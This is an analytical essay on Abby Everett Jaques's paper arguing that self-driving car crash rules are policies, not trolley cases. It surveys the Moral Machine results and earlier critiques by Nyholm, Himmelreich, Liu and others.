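# Abby Everett Jaques on why programming self-driving cars is a policy choice, not a trolley case

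## The trolley problem, the Moral Machine and Jaques's paper

*Why the Moral Machine is a Monster* (2019) is a short paper on the ethics of self-driving cars by the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques. It criticises the Moral Machine, an online survey from the MIT Media Lab that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The survey is modelled on the trolley case, an imagined situation in which an agent who knows the outcomes must choose who will be harmed. Jaques thinks this model is unsuitable because a trolley case concerns one choice by one agent, while a car's program governs every car that runs it.

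### Two trolley cases and their uses

In the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workers on the track. A bystander can throw a switch and send it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. In both cases, one person dies and five live if the bystander acts, but most people accept throwing the switch and object to pushing the man.

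The trolley problem is the question of what explains that difference. In *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays by several philosophers, Hallvard Lillehammer notes that the problem proper requires a pair of cases with the same harms but different verdicts, so a single trolley dilemma does not raise it.

Philippa Foot (1967) presented the first such pair in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In one case, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only towards five men or towards one. In the other, a judge can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot wanted to test the doctrine of the double effect, which Catholic writers used to decide when a doctor may end a pregnancy. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at that harm.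 The doctrine fits the pair well because the judge needs the innocent man dead, while the driver would be glad to see the man on the track escape.

But Foot then added a hospital where doctors could save five patients by manufacturing a gas. Making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom they cannot move. Nobody aims at the sixth patient's death, so the doctrine gives no reason to forbid making the gas, but it still seems wrong. Foot concluded that the main distinction is between the duty not to injure people and the less strict duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge and the doctors would be injuring one person to help others.

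Lillehammer traces both the name of the problem and the footbridge case to a 1976 article by Judith Jarvis Thomson, "Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem". Thomson replaced Foot's driver with Frank, a passenger on a trolley whose driver has just died of shock. If Frank leaves the trolley alone, he lets the five die but does not kill them, so on Foot's account he may not turn it onto the one. Thomson thought it plain that he may. She proposed, in a passage quoted in the course notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*, that what matters is whether the agent distributes the threat by doing something to the threat itself or to a person. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the switch and footbridge cases their now-standard form and explained the difference between them through rights. She argued that pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he survives,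 whereas turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights.

Foot and Thomson both used judgments about what someone should do in a single described situation as evidence about general principles, not as rules for tram drivers. According to Harvard University's *Case Study 2* (2007), a handout for a seminar on philosophical method, one benefit is that a principle that explains the clear cases can then settle similar ones where people are unsure. The cases have to be artificial for this to work. Foot remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, but she deliberately set that uncertainty aside to isolate the distinction she was testing. At the end of the 1976 article, Thomson warned against mechanically applying the thesis that killing is worse than letting die to disputes about abortion, euthanasia or scarce medical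 resources.

Jaques uses "trolley problem" more loosely, for both the single dilemma and surveys modelled on it. She objects to using such dilemmas to program cars and does not address Foot's and Thomson's question.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016. Its makers wanted to learn what the public expected of crash rules, the instructions that determine whom or what a car hits when it cannot avoid a collision. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, published in *Nature*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people had taken part by December 2017.

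A user of the survey's main mode saw two pictures under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one the car stayed on course, and in the other it swerved. Either way, the car killed one group of one to five characters and spared another, and the user only had to click on the preferable outcome. In the paper's example, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it.

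Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of which the software drew entirely at random. Of the other twelve, two each tested gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of lives. In these twelve, the software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a user would almost never see the same one twice. The 20 characters included doctors, pregnant women and criminals, whom the researchers added mostly for variety and did not tie to any of the nine factors.

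To separate the factors, Awad and colleagues calculated a difference between two probabilities for each. For age it was

ΔP = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old),

averaged over everything else that varied. A value of zero would mean that age made no difference. The actual value was 0.49. Since each screen spared one group and killed the other, the younger group must have survived roughly three times out of four.

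Users' three strong preferences were for sparing the young over the old, humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. They moderately favoured people who crossed legally, and only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. Users spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and the cat least often, followed by the criminal and then the dog.

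None of these preferences changed direction with the respondents' age, gender, education, income, politics or religion. Preferences varied more between countries. The researchers used cluster analysis to sort the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three groups, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group, which is mostly Latin American countries and places with some French influence, showed a weaker preference for humans over pets and strong preferences for women and for the fit. Users in countries with more economic inequality treated characters of high and low status more unequally.

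The users were self-selected, and most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues therefore warned policymakers against taking the data as the final word on what societies want. They also conceded that no real car would know for certain who was in front of it or who would die, and said they had assumed such certainty to keep the project tractable.

### Jaques and the 2019 paper

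Jaques earned a doctorate in philosophy at MIT and stayed on as a postdoctoral associate and as project lead for the ethics of AI at the MIT Quest for Intelligence, according to Stanford University's *Abby Jaques / Political Theory Workshop*. She also created and taught an MIT course called Ethics of Technology. WHYY's *Solving the tech industry's ethics problem could start in the classroom* describes a class exercise in which students had to set a rule for sharing a bag of treats before they knew exactly what was in it. They voted to let people choose according to randomly assigned numbers. The bag held baked goods, and no student asked who was vegan until Jaques had emptied it.

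Jain Family Institute's *Workshop in Ethical Engineering* lists Jaques as a teacher of a January course at MIT alongside Edmond Awad, first author of the *Nature* paper on the survey. In her own paper, Jaques calls the Moral Machine "a good-faith effort".

That paper is ten pages long. Jason Millar led a discussion of it on 13 April 2019 at We Robot, a conference on robotics, law and policy. In the abstract for the event, Jaques promised to trace several seemingly separate worries about the survey to a few basic errors of method. The paper doesn't seem to have been published later in a journal or book, since a search for the exact title finds only the conference copy and a repost. It is best read as a workshop paper, and several of its arguments get no more than a paragraph.

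### The complaints that Jaques does not think central

Engineers had already objected that trolley cases focus on emergencies that hardly ever happen. Jaques cites Karl Iagnemma, a co-founder of the self-driving company nuTonomy. On this view, engineers have more pressing situations to deal with, and talk of cars choosing their victims may frighten the public away from a technology that should make roads safer. Jaques agrees, but this is a limited objection to the survey, because the rarity of the dilemmas affects how much attention they deserve without settling what a car should do in one. Awad and colleagues had also noted that nobody knows how often such dilemmas arise, since drivers who die cannot report one and survivors may not have noticed it. They added that even a rare case needs an answer in advance.

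A survey also records what people say they prefer, not what they should prefer. Jaques observes that majority preference is not usually a reliable guide to what is right, and that the US Constitution protects minorities for that reason. She calls many of the survey's results "actively repugnant". Awad and colleagues would not dispute the general point. They deny that public opinion must be the primary arbiter, and they point out that the preference for sparing the young clashes with German guidelines of 2017, which prohibit distinctions by personal features such as age. In summarising the findings, Jaques writes that people favour the fit and wealthy and sacrifice the old, the overweight and the homeless, but she does not mention that the effects for fitness and status were weaker than the effect for age.

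She spends longer on the ranking by "social value", which puts doctors at the top, businesspeople just below them, unmarked people in the middle, homeless people near the bottom and criminals last. In her view these labels have no moral content. She asks why any businessperson should count for more than every teacher. Many homeless people are combat veterans, and "criminal" covers both someone with a marijuana conviction and a neo-Nazi mass shooter. Larry Nassar, who molested hundreds of young gymnasts, was a doctor. The *Nature* paper uses the term "social status", and its nine factors didn't include doctors or criminals, so some of these examples don't bear on its published estimate for status. They do apply to the screens shown to users, which included both.

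Better labels would not help, because nobody could calculate a person's social value. Jaques adapts an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show this. Suppose the car spares a kind young doctor who goes on to save many lives. If one of her patients becomes a second Hitler, the world would have been better if the car had hit her. To know anyone's full value, one would have to follow every causal chain involving that person until the heat death of the universe. This argument works against a claim to know total value, but it applies too broadly. Nobody can trace the remote effects of a traffic rule either, and Jaques wants to judge rules by the patterns they produce, so she cannot let unforeseeable effects defeat every estimate.

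A car would also have to judge a person's social value from their appearance. Jaques remarks that some cancer researchers dress like homeless people and some serial killers wear Savile Row suits. Humans judge badly by looks, and she sees no reason to think that cars could do it at all. This objection is strong for occupation and character, but much weaker for counting the people in the road or roughly telling a child from an adult. However, Jaques also takes the moral equality of persons as a starting point for moral and political theory, so she thinks favouring the more "valuable" would be misguided even if a car could identify them.

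Jaques also objects that users must choose with little to go on except labels such as "large" or "homeless", so they choose arbitrarily or, more likely, from bias. She rejects the defence that the survey merely records biases people already had, because asking whether a car should kill the large woman or the fit man already suggests that size might be a reason.

Users had some ways round this, such as adopting a simple rule like always letting the car drive on, which Awad and colleagues mention. A user who ignored fitness would have pulled the estimate for fitness towards zero. The estimate was not zero, so at least some users took fitness into account. We cannot tell from the data whether they already had that preference or took it from the screen, because there was no button for answering that the two groups had an equal claim.

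The designers could fix these problems by removing status, fitness and any other irrelevant or invisible features. They could then ask users only whether a car should hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk or swerve into a bystander, and perhaps whether it matters that the pedestrian is jaywalking. Jaques grants that somebody has to decide which features count, but she holds that users would still be answering the wrong question, because they would be judging a single crash when an algorithm is a policy.

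## Jaques's argument that an algorithm is a policy

Jaques puts her main objection in a slogan: "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Her argument for it has four steps:

1. A program applies the same rule wherever it runs.
2. The right way to judge a rule is by the pattern of results it creates.
3. Nobody can see that pattern by looking at one crash.
4. So an answer that is acceptable in one crash may be wrong as a rule.

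Jaques wants people to ask what kind of world a rule would create if it applied generally, and who would gain and lose in it. She calls this structural analysis.

### One program in many cars

Jaques writes about algorithms and never mentions fleets, but a robotaxi fleet is the easiest example of one program governing many cars. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the robotaxi company Waymo reported that the defect was present in 100% of the 3,067 vehicles covered.

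Waymo designed its software to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no trouble at school buses until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing and its stop arm was out. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and no collisions. In November it updated every affected car within two weeks, so that staying stopped took priority over getting out of the way.

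The update may not have been enough. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the regulator is investigating because cars kept passing stopped school buses. At the end of November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) described two more software recalls, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Each appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

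The Waymo school bus incidents are good evidence that one program can give thousands of cars the same fault, although they concern ordinary driving and not a crash rule. They are weaker evidence that nobody can judge a rule from one case. Anyone who saw a single car drive past the stop arm could tell that something was wrong, even if Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such incidents. The cars passed school buses only in certain circumstances, so a policy can contain many conditions, as long as every car responds to them in the same way. Jaques's examples assume that all the cars share one rule. If companies write different programs, each program is a policy only for the cars that run it, and the pattern on the road depends on the mix of programs.

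Anthropic applies the same idea to a chatbot. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, on the grounds that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most senders are probably curious or worried about safety, so an answer is probably fine. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt people. Car programmers face the same difficulty, because they have to settle the response before they know who will be affected.

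### Anderson and Garfinkel

Jaques quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to show that a pattern can be bad even if no single step in it is. Anderson wrote in 2012 that a series of transactions can start from a just position, and each can be just by local standards, yet their cumulative effects may be disastrous. A structural theory therefore assesses the whole system of rules and restricts which rules are permissible. Jaques gives John Rawls's theory of justice as the standard example.

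Applied to cars, the idea is that a driver who swerves away from a child and hits an old man may have done nothing wrong. But if every car makes the same choice, the old person is hit every time, even though no crash looks worse than the first. Anderson says only that the effects may be disastrous, and whether they are depends on the rule the cars follow.

Jaques takes a stronger claim from Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981). In her summary, which she calls very rough, nobody can adequately explain social phenomena by looking at individuals, because individuals' features are not independent. For example, one person's preferences depend partly on other people's, and a list of separate preferences leaves that out. Similarly, where people walk depends on how cars behave, and which crashes happen depends on where people walk, so a crash rule can change the situations it was meant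 for.

Garfinkel's subject is explanation, however, while Jaques wants a conclusion about what cars should do. Even if explaining why more old people than young people die on the roads may require studying the whole traffic system, someone could still be right about what should have happened in a particular crash without doing so. Jaques says that methodological individualism, the habit of explaining or judging social matters only through individual people and their separate choices, is "never the right way" to approach social phenomena. Her summary of Garfinkel supports rejecting it when explaining social phenomena, but gives much less support for rejecting it when judging them.

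### The weak claim and the strong claim

The four steps support only the weak claim that answers about single cases may not generalise. Jaques also claims that the Moral Machine and similar surveys "guarantee that respondents will answer wrongly" because they ask the wrong questions. But people who leave out relevant information can still arrive at the right answer, so she would have to show that every answer to a single case fails when applied as a general rule.

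At least one of the survey users' strong preferences, to save the larger group, seems to do rather well under structural analysis. The paper contains no structural objection to it, and a person who doesn't know where she will be standing when a car fails is more likely to be in the larger group than in the smaller one.

Jaques might mean that users choose the right answer for the wrong reasons. That is plausible, but then she is criticising how people reached their answers, which the survey did not record. Or she might mean that both options are wrong, because the right response is to leave the outcome to chance or to redesign the road. This could be true of a choice between an old person and a young one, but it is harder to believe of a choice between a child and a cat.

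Jaques also says users ask themselves what they would do if forced to choose. The question on the screen was what the self-driving car should do. A user could have read that as a question about all such cars, although there was nothing in the pictures to suggest that reading.

### The supermarket car park

The first rule that Jaques examines would have a car swerve away from a baby in a stroller and hit an elderly person instead. She accepts that this is tempting in a single crash, but argues that as a general rule it would drive the elderly out of public places. She imagines a supermarket car park where children dart about because they know the cars will spare them, and where old people are "almost certain to be run over" as the cars veer around the children. Old people have the same right to go to the grocery as anyone else, so she concludes that the choice cannot be based on age, nor on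 wealth or fitness.

Some invented numbers help test this. Suppose a country has 10 million old people, and 1,000 times a year a car must kill either one old person or one young person. If the choices split evenly, 500 old people die, and an old person's yearly risk is 1 in 20,000. If every car spares the young, 1,000 old people die and the risk doubles to 1 in 10,000, although the total number of deaths is the same.

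The uniform rule doubles old people's risk from these crashes and puts the whole burden on them. Nobody could measure this systematic disadvantage from one crash. But it is far from near-certain death, since it would take five million such crashes in a year to kill half of all old people.

Jaques could answer that children would become careless once they knew the rule, which would make unavoidable crashes more common. If there were ten times as many, an old person's yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000, which is a serious danger but still wouldn't make a trip to the shops close to fatal. Her scenario requires cars to swerve towards old people routinely, but a crash rule applies only when a car cannot avoid a collision, and cars in a car park are usually going slowly enough to brake.

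Her best reply is that unequal standing is wrong even when the risk is low. A law that allowed the police to search only people with red hair would be objectionable even if they hardly ever searched anyone. Similarly, a crash rule that always sacrifices old people ranks them below others even if few of them die. This is a better argument than the prediction about the car park, and it fits with what Jaques says about equality and the right to go to the grocery. However, it relies less on the pattern of results, since someone who thinks a life doesn't count for less at eighty can object after looking at just one crash. Generality still matters, because a rule written in advance gives the ranking an official status that a driver's reflex doesn't have.

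Age is also a harder case than wealth, because everyone who lives long enough is young and then old. A rule that spares the young protects each person early in life and puts them at greater risk later, so its defenders can say that it treats people equally over their whole lives. Those who were already old when the rule came in could fairly complain that they bear the added risk without having had the protection. Jaques doesn't discuss this argument.

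### Pavements, jaywalkers and liability to harm

Jaques considers a rule that cars must avoid pedestrians in the street even if that means swerving onto the pavement. She argues that all pedestrians would then have reason to walk in the street, because the pavement would be too risky. This is her clearest example of a rule that changes people's behaviour, but she overstates the change. A car would swerve onto the pavement only if somebody was in its way and it couldn't stop. As long as nearly everyone kept to the pavement, this would rarely happen, and the pavement would still be the safer place to walk.

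A simpler objection to the rule is that it moves the danger from people who walked into the road to people who stayed out of it. Antti Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), describes three students who race each other home from a party and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot brake in time and can miss them only by steering onto the pavement, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer towards Sven, even to save three lives, because the students' recklessness created the danger. He agrees with Jaques about steering onto the pavement, but he reasons from a single crash.

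His reason also counts against what Jaques says about jaywalkers. She considers a rule under which a car avoids pedestrians who cross legally but not those who jaywalk. In her view, this amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking, and people do not deserve to die for small wrongs. She adds that traffic in a place like Manhattan is so dense that people who never jaywalked might never get across the street.

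Kauppinen would agree that jaywalkers don't deserve to die. His claim is about liability. A person is liable to a certain harm if, through her own actions, she has lost the right not to suffer it. To be liable in an accident, she must have acted voluntarily, been in a position to know that her action might create a dangerous situation, and had a reasonable alternative. Other things being equal, more of the risk should then fall on her than on someone who isn't liable. Kauppinen contrasts the students with three marathon runners who follow misleading signs into traffic. The runners also caused the danger, but they couldn't have known about it, so they keep their full rights, and the driver should steer towards one bystander instead of the three of them.

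According to Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), Frances Kamm, who has written extensively on the trolley problem, made nearly the same point in 2020. Unlike the people in the trolley cases she discusses, someone in a real crash may be more to blame than the others for being in danger.

A jaywalker can be liable to bear more of a risk without deserving death. A punishment is an extra harm imposed because someone did wrong, while liability only helps determine who bears a harm that somebody will suffer anyway. If a car can brake, a pedestrian's jaywalking doesn't justify hitting her. The phrase "death penalty" is therefore fair if cars do nothing to avoid jaywalkers, which is one way to read the rule that Jaques describes. But it misdescribes a rule that gives a jaywalker more of the risk when the only alternative is to hit someone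 on the pavement.

Structural analysis doesn't clearly favour Jaques here either, because Kauppinen also argues from the effects of a general rule. He notes that if people ignored responsibility when distributing accidental harm, they would have less incentive to avoid creating danger, and there would be more harm overall. Jaques similarly worries that sparing all pedestrians would encourage people to walk in the street.

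The two agree more on practical questions. A pedestrian in Manhattan who has no other way to cross lacks a reasonable alternative, so she isn't liable by Kauppinen's test. In 2020, Kauppinen also thought that existing and near-future cars could not detect the cues that distinguish reckless people from unlucky ones. Programmers could use the crossing signal as a substitute, but then the car would treat someone who misread a sign like someone who ran out on a dare. People presumably jaywalk most where there are few crossings, so many of the deaths would happen there. A rule against jaywalkers could therefore be a bad policy even if Kauppinen and Kamm are right about liability.

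### Safer streets and a chance-based rule

Jaques would prefer fewer of these crashes. She suggests guardrails to stop people from crossing in dangerous places, enough crossings in the right spots, and clear sightlines around them so that cars can detect pedestrians in time to stop. Someone choosing between two pictures of a crash can't propose any of this, which is a good reason not to base road policy on such pictures alone. But the people who program a car don't build the crossings and have to release software for the streets that exist. Jaques accepts that hard choices will remain.

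Jaques thinks the right rule for crashes that nobody can prevent may be "chancy", because it seems unfair to fix winners and losers in advance when luck has put them in that situation. In the invented car park example, a coin toss would return an old person's yearly risk to 1 in 20,000 without ranking anyone.

Choosing at random is much less attractive when the groups differ in size. Suppose 1,000 cars must each hit either one person or five. About 3,000 people die if the cars toss a coin, compared with 1,000 if they always hit the one person. Jaques doesn't say whether her rule would take numbers into account.

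The odds need not be equal, though. Kauppinen imagines a well-maintained self-driving car that goes out of control and must either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or take its user into a ravine. He thinks the user is slightly liable, because he chose to travel by car knowing that this puts other people at some risk. The car cannot split the harm between them, but its programmers could have it choose at random, with odds that put more of the risk on the user.

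## Earlier critiques of the trolley comparison

Jaques acknowledges that she is not the first to doubt whether the trolley problem helps with self-driving cars, but the only earlier critic she cites is Iagnemma, as a representative example. By March 2019 several philosophers and at least one legal scholar, none of whom appear in her reference list, had criticised the comparison in print, and some had already made parts of her argument that an algorithm is a policy.

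The overlap doesn't show that Jaques borrowed from earlier critics, because others in this debate had already reached the same idea independently. Nyholm recalls that in 2015 he and his colleague Jilles Smids thought somebody should examine the comparison sceptically. They soon learned that another researcher, Noah Goodall, had had the same thought.

### Deciding before the crash

The earliest example comes from the trolley literature itself. According to Nyholm, Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance in her 1996 book *Morality, Mortality*. Its programmers could make it always prioritize getting dying patients to hospital quickly, even if this meant crashing into pedestrians, or make it never do so. Kamm asked whether the first program could ever be justified.

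Kamm's ambulance case concerns a standing rule, which may be judged differently from a single journey. Suppose fast driving saves ten patients a year in a town and kills one pedestrian. Most people would condemn a driver who knowingly ran someone over to save a patient. But anyone in the town could turn out to be the patient or the pedestrian, so programming the ambulance to drive fast might lower everybody's risk of dying. The rule here looks better than the single act, whereas in Jaques's examples a choice that seems acceptable once looks worse as a rule. Kamm has since written that her ambulance differs in important ways from real self-driving cars.

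In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich finds four objections to trolley cases in Goodall's 2016 paper, *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. The cases pose a false dilemma, since a car has more than two options. They also assume certainty about both the outcomes and the surroundings, and they are rare. Himmelreich drops the last objection because programmers must prepare for rare crashes too. Goodall would have programmers manage risk instead of solving trolley cases. This brings them closer to thinking about policy, since a small risk matters mainly because cars take it repeatedly. But a programmer could reduce the total risk without considering who bears the remaining risk.

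Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, described three differences between programming a car and facing a trolley case. The first is who decides, and when. In their view the most important moral decision comes "at the planning stage", and the car's split-second "decisions" only carry it out. Citizens, lawyers, engineers, manufacturers and others have to negotiate that plan, and they may consider anything they think relevant. The person at the switch decides alone and on the spot, knowing only a few stipulated facts. Jason Millar proposed letting owners choose their own car's settings, but Nyholm and Smids reply that society would still have to decide together whether to give owners that right.

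The second difference is responsibility. Philosophy teachers usually tell students to ignore whether the bystander would go to prison, but people who sell, use or permit self-driving cars have to consider who will be held responsible for a death.

The third is uncertainty, which Nyholm and Smids illustrate with a truck that veers towards a self-driving car carrying five people. The car can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. It is uncertain how heavy the truck's load is, whether the truck driver will steer back, and whether the man will jump clear. Many people would refuse to let the car swerve if it were certain to kill the man, but might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save the five. Programmers therefore can't use a survey that stipulates certain death to decide how much risk to the man is acceptable.

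In a footnote, Nyholm and Smids come very close to Jaques's conclusion that an answer acceptable in one crash may be wrong as a policy. Following a reviewer's suggestion, they write that different moral principles might apply to programming a car and to judging a driver in an emergency. For example, minimising expected deaths may work better as a planner's aim than as a standard for judging someone who had to react at once. However, they attribute this difference to timing, whereas Jaques attributes it to the same choice being repeated across many crashes. They don't ask what pattern of deaths would follow if every car ran the same program.

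Two other papers looked beyond the moment of the crash. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) called for a system-level analysis of self-driving cars. Himmelreich cites them on standards for communication between vehicles and on central control of intersections, which no one can design by considering one car at a time. But by "system" Borenstein and his colleagues mean the traffic network, while Jaques is mainly concerned with social advantage and disadvantage.

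Nassim JafariNaimi (2018) concluded that principles that seem to solve survey scenarios "may or may not serve" similar situations in real life. Her reasons, as quoted by Nyholm, are that real situations are deeply uncertain, that our own place in them matters, and that our actions have broad and long-range consequences. This is the weak claim in Jaques's argument, that answers about single cases may not generalise. JafariNaimi's point about long-range consequences differs from Jaques's worry about patterns that appear only when many cars do the same thing, because even a single action can have long-range consequences. JafariNaimi also objected that the comparison imposes a "utilitarian" framing and reduces ethics to numbers. Nyholm points out that Foot and Thomson used trolley cases to illustrate distinctions that are not utilitarian.

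### Himmelreich on crosswalks and scale

Himmelreich came closest to Jaques's slogan when he wrote "Algorithms become policy" in *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*. Smithsonian magazine published the article, which was written for general readers, in March 2018, a year before her paper.

Himmelreich's example is a car approaching a crosswalk where visibility is poor. A human driver slows down by feel, but an engineer has to specify how much the car should slow. The right speed depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely pedestrians are in that neighbourhood at that hour. Engineers can't just have the car copy human drivers, who yield less readily to some people than to others. He mentions a study in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white ones before they could cross, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer.

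The engineers' choice applies to every car with that program at every crosswalk. Suppose 10 million cars each pass ten crosswalks a day, and one setting raises the chance of killing somebody by one in a billion each time. The cars make 36.5 billion approaches a year, so the setting would cause about 36 more deaths annually. At the same rate, a single driver would take about 270,000 years to cause one extra death. Himmelreich therefore thinks the people who program cars should agonise over crosswalks, even though human drivers needn't.

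Himmelreich thinks the trade-offs between safety, traffic flow and pollution deserve more attention than crash dilemmas. Slowing down more would save lives but hold up traffic. A car going faster than walking pace can't be sure of avoiding a child who runs out at the last second, yet nobody wants all traffic to move at walking pace. Acceleration and braking also affect pollution.

Himmelreich also asks who would gain and lose. In US law, damages for a death depend partly on the income that the victim's dependants have lost. A manufacturer therefore has a financial reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones. He also notes that pedestrians may learn to exploit cars that always yield. Jaques later imagined a similar case, with children darting about a car park.

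Jaques applies the policy point to crash rules, but Himmelreich doubts that cars will often need them, because a trolley case requires a crash that is unavoidable and an agent who still controls who is harmed. If the car's systems fail together, it can't choose whom to harm. If a pedestrian steps out in front of a slow car, the car may be able to steer into a wall, but its passenger would probably survive, so the two harms are unequal. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car may not have time to steer. Himmelreich admits that he can't settle these engineering questions, and Geoff Keeling has since defended the cases as deliberate idealisations. But if Himmelreich is right, his doubt also counts against Jaques's examples, because a crash rule that cars hardly ever use can't produce much of a pattern of advantage. Ordinary driving would then be the first place to look for such patterns.

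Himmelreich's other main objection is that trolley cases call for a moral answer when people need a political one. Someone who solves a trolley case chooses an action and justifies it, usually with a moral theory. But reasonable people disagree deeply about such choices and still have to share the roads. They therefore need a way to settle on a rule despite their different values, perhaps through compromise. Before his paper appeared, he said in an interview for Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* that his main complaint about the trolley problem was that it is "so individualistic".

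Jaques uses the same word as Himmelreich for a different fault, which is that one crash doesn't reveal the pattern a rule creates. Himmelreich means that one person's considered judgment can't settle a matter on which a society is divided. Jaques could answer her own objection and still face his, because two people who imagine the same car park might agree about who would die there but disagree about whether the rule is unjust. She doesn't say how they should resolve this. But a political compromise needs some account of what each rule would do to people, and her method supplies one.

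### Liu on structural discrimination

Jaques's argument is closest to that of the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), although the slogan is closest to Himmelreich. Liu argued that trolley cases focus on an isolated decision and hide its cumulative effects. Because many cars may share the same code, its preferences are "multiplied across fleets of vehicles", and choices that are justifiable individually may be disastrous together. Liu had presented an earlier version in *Structural discrimination and autonomous vehicles* (2016).

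One of Liu's examples, adapted from the philosopher Patrick Lin, is almost the same as Jaques's example of the baby and the elderly person. Liu adds that a system that repeatedly put the risk on elderly women would unlawfully discriminate by sex and age. In another of Lin's examples, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car programmed to minimise harm hits the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Applied as a rule, this puts the burden on people who took precautions.

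Liu also imagines an "immunity device" that makes cars steer away from whoever carries it. If everybody had one, it would be useless, so companies might sell different ranks of protection, and the car would hit the person with the lowest rank. This fanciful example shows that in an unavoidable crash, protecting one person means endangering another.

Unlike Jaques, Liu asks whether the victims of such a pattern could go to court, and is pessimistic. Each decision can be defended on its own, and discrimination law often requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when the bias builds up from many small choices. The same problem can arise without a written rule, since learning programs with similar goals may converge on similar behaviour. The policy point therefore also applies to cars whose makers never specified whom to hit.

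### Lifeboats and guardrails

Jaques's proposal to change the street also has a precedent. Nyholm describes a 2001 lecture in which the novelist Dorothy Allison discussed whether to send the only lifeboat to five people or to one. Allison refused to answer and said the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood endorsed her reaction in 2011 and extended it to trolley cases, where he thought the real moral issue was usually how anyone had let the situation arise. In a passage that Nyholm and Smids quote, Wood adds that public agencies or regulated companies run real trolleys, and that bystanders should be physically unable to reach the switches.

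Jaques's guardrails and clear sightlines serve the same purpose as the extra lifeboats. But Allison and Wood reject the dilemma, while Jaques accepts that some hard choices will remain and suggests leaving them to chance. Her position suits programmers better because a car will do something even if, as Wood can say, it is indeterminate what the agent should do.

Himmelreich also wanted to rethink the street, but in nearly the opposite direction from adding guardrails. He wondered whether cities would need crosswalks at all, since self-driving cars might make it safe to cross anywhere. He told Justice Everywhere that expecting pedestrians to stop jaywalking was a way of "shirking the responsibility". Both were thinking about the whole traffic system, so that approach alone doesn't determine what the street should look like.

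### What Jaques added

The table lists the point in each earlier work that comes closest to Jaques's argument.

| Work | Closest point to Jaques |
|---|---|
| Kamm (1996) | Asks whether a program chosen in advance is justified |
| Goodall (2016) | Replaces dilemmas with risk management |
| Nyholm and Smids (2016) | Groups decide before any crash happens |
| Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) | Calls for analysis of the whole system |
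| JafariNaimi (2018) | Answers to survey scenarios may not carry over |
| Himmelreich (2018) | Repetition turns driving behaviour into policy |
| Liu (2018) | Defensible single choices can add up to discrimination |

Earlier critics had therefore already raised the central idea before 2019, and had also considered who gains and loses. Jaques's most distinctive contribution seems to be turning these concerns into a short test, which is to imagine a crash rule being applied generally, and using it on one rule after another. Liu had done something similar with age, but Jaques also tested rules that sound neutral, such as always avoiding pedestrians in the street, and took into account how people would change their behaviour in response.

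Himmelreich and Liu criticised individualistic thinking about self-driving cars, but Jaques goes further and rejects methodological individualism for all social phenomena, appealing to Anderson, Garfinkel and "a long tradition of feminist philosophy and social science". This gives her paper a theoretical basis that the other critiques lack, but it also commits her to a much broader claim than her conclusion about crash rules requires.

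Jaques and Liu also disagree about surveys. Liu suggested democratising the trolley problem by collecting the views of pedestrians as well as passengers, and cited the Moral Machine as a step towards this. Jaques thinks that asking more people the same question would only collect more wrong answers. At the end of her paper, she says she hopes to build something as entertaining as the Moral Machine to ask people about the structure instead.

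## Whether judgments about single cases can guide a policy

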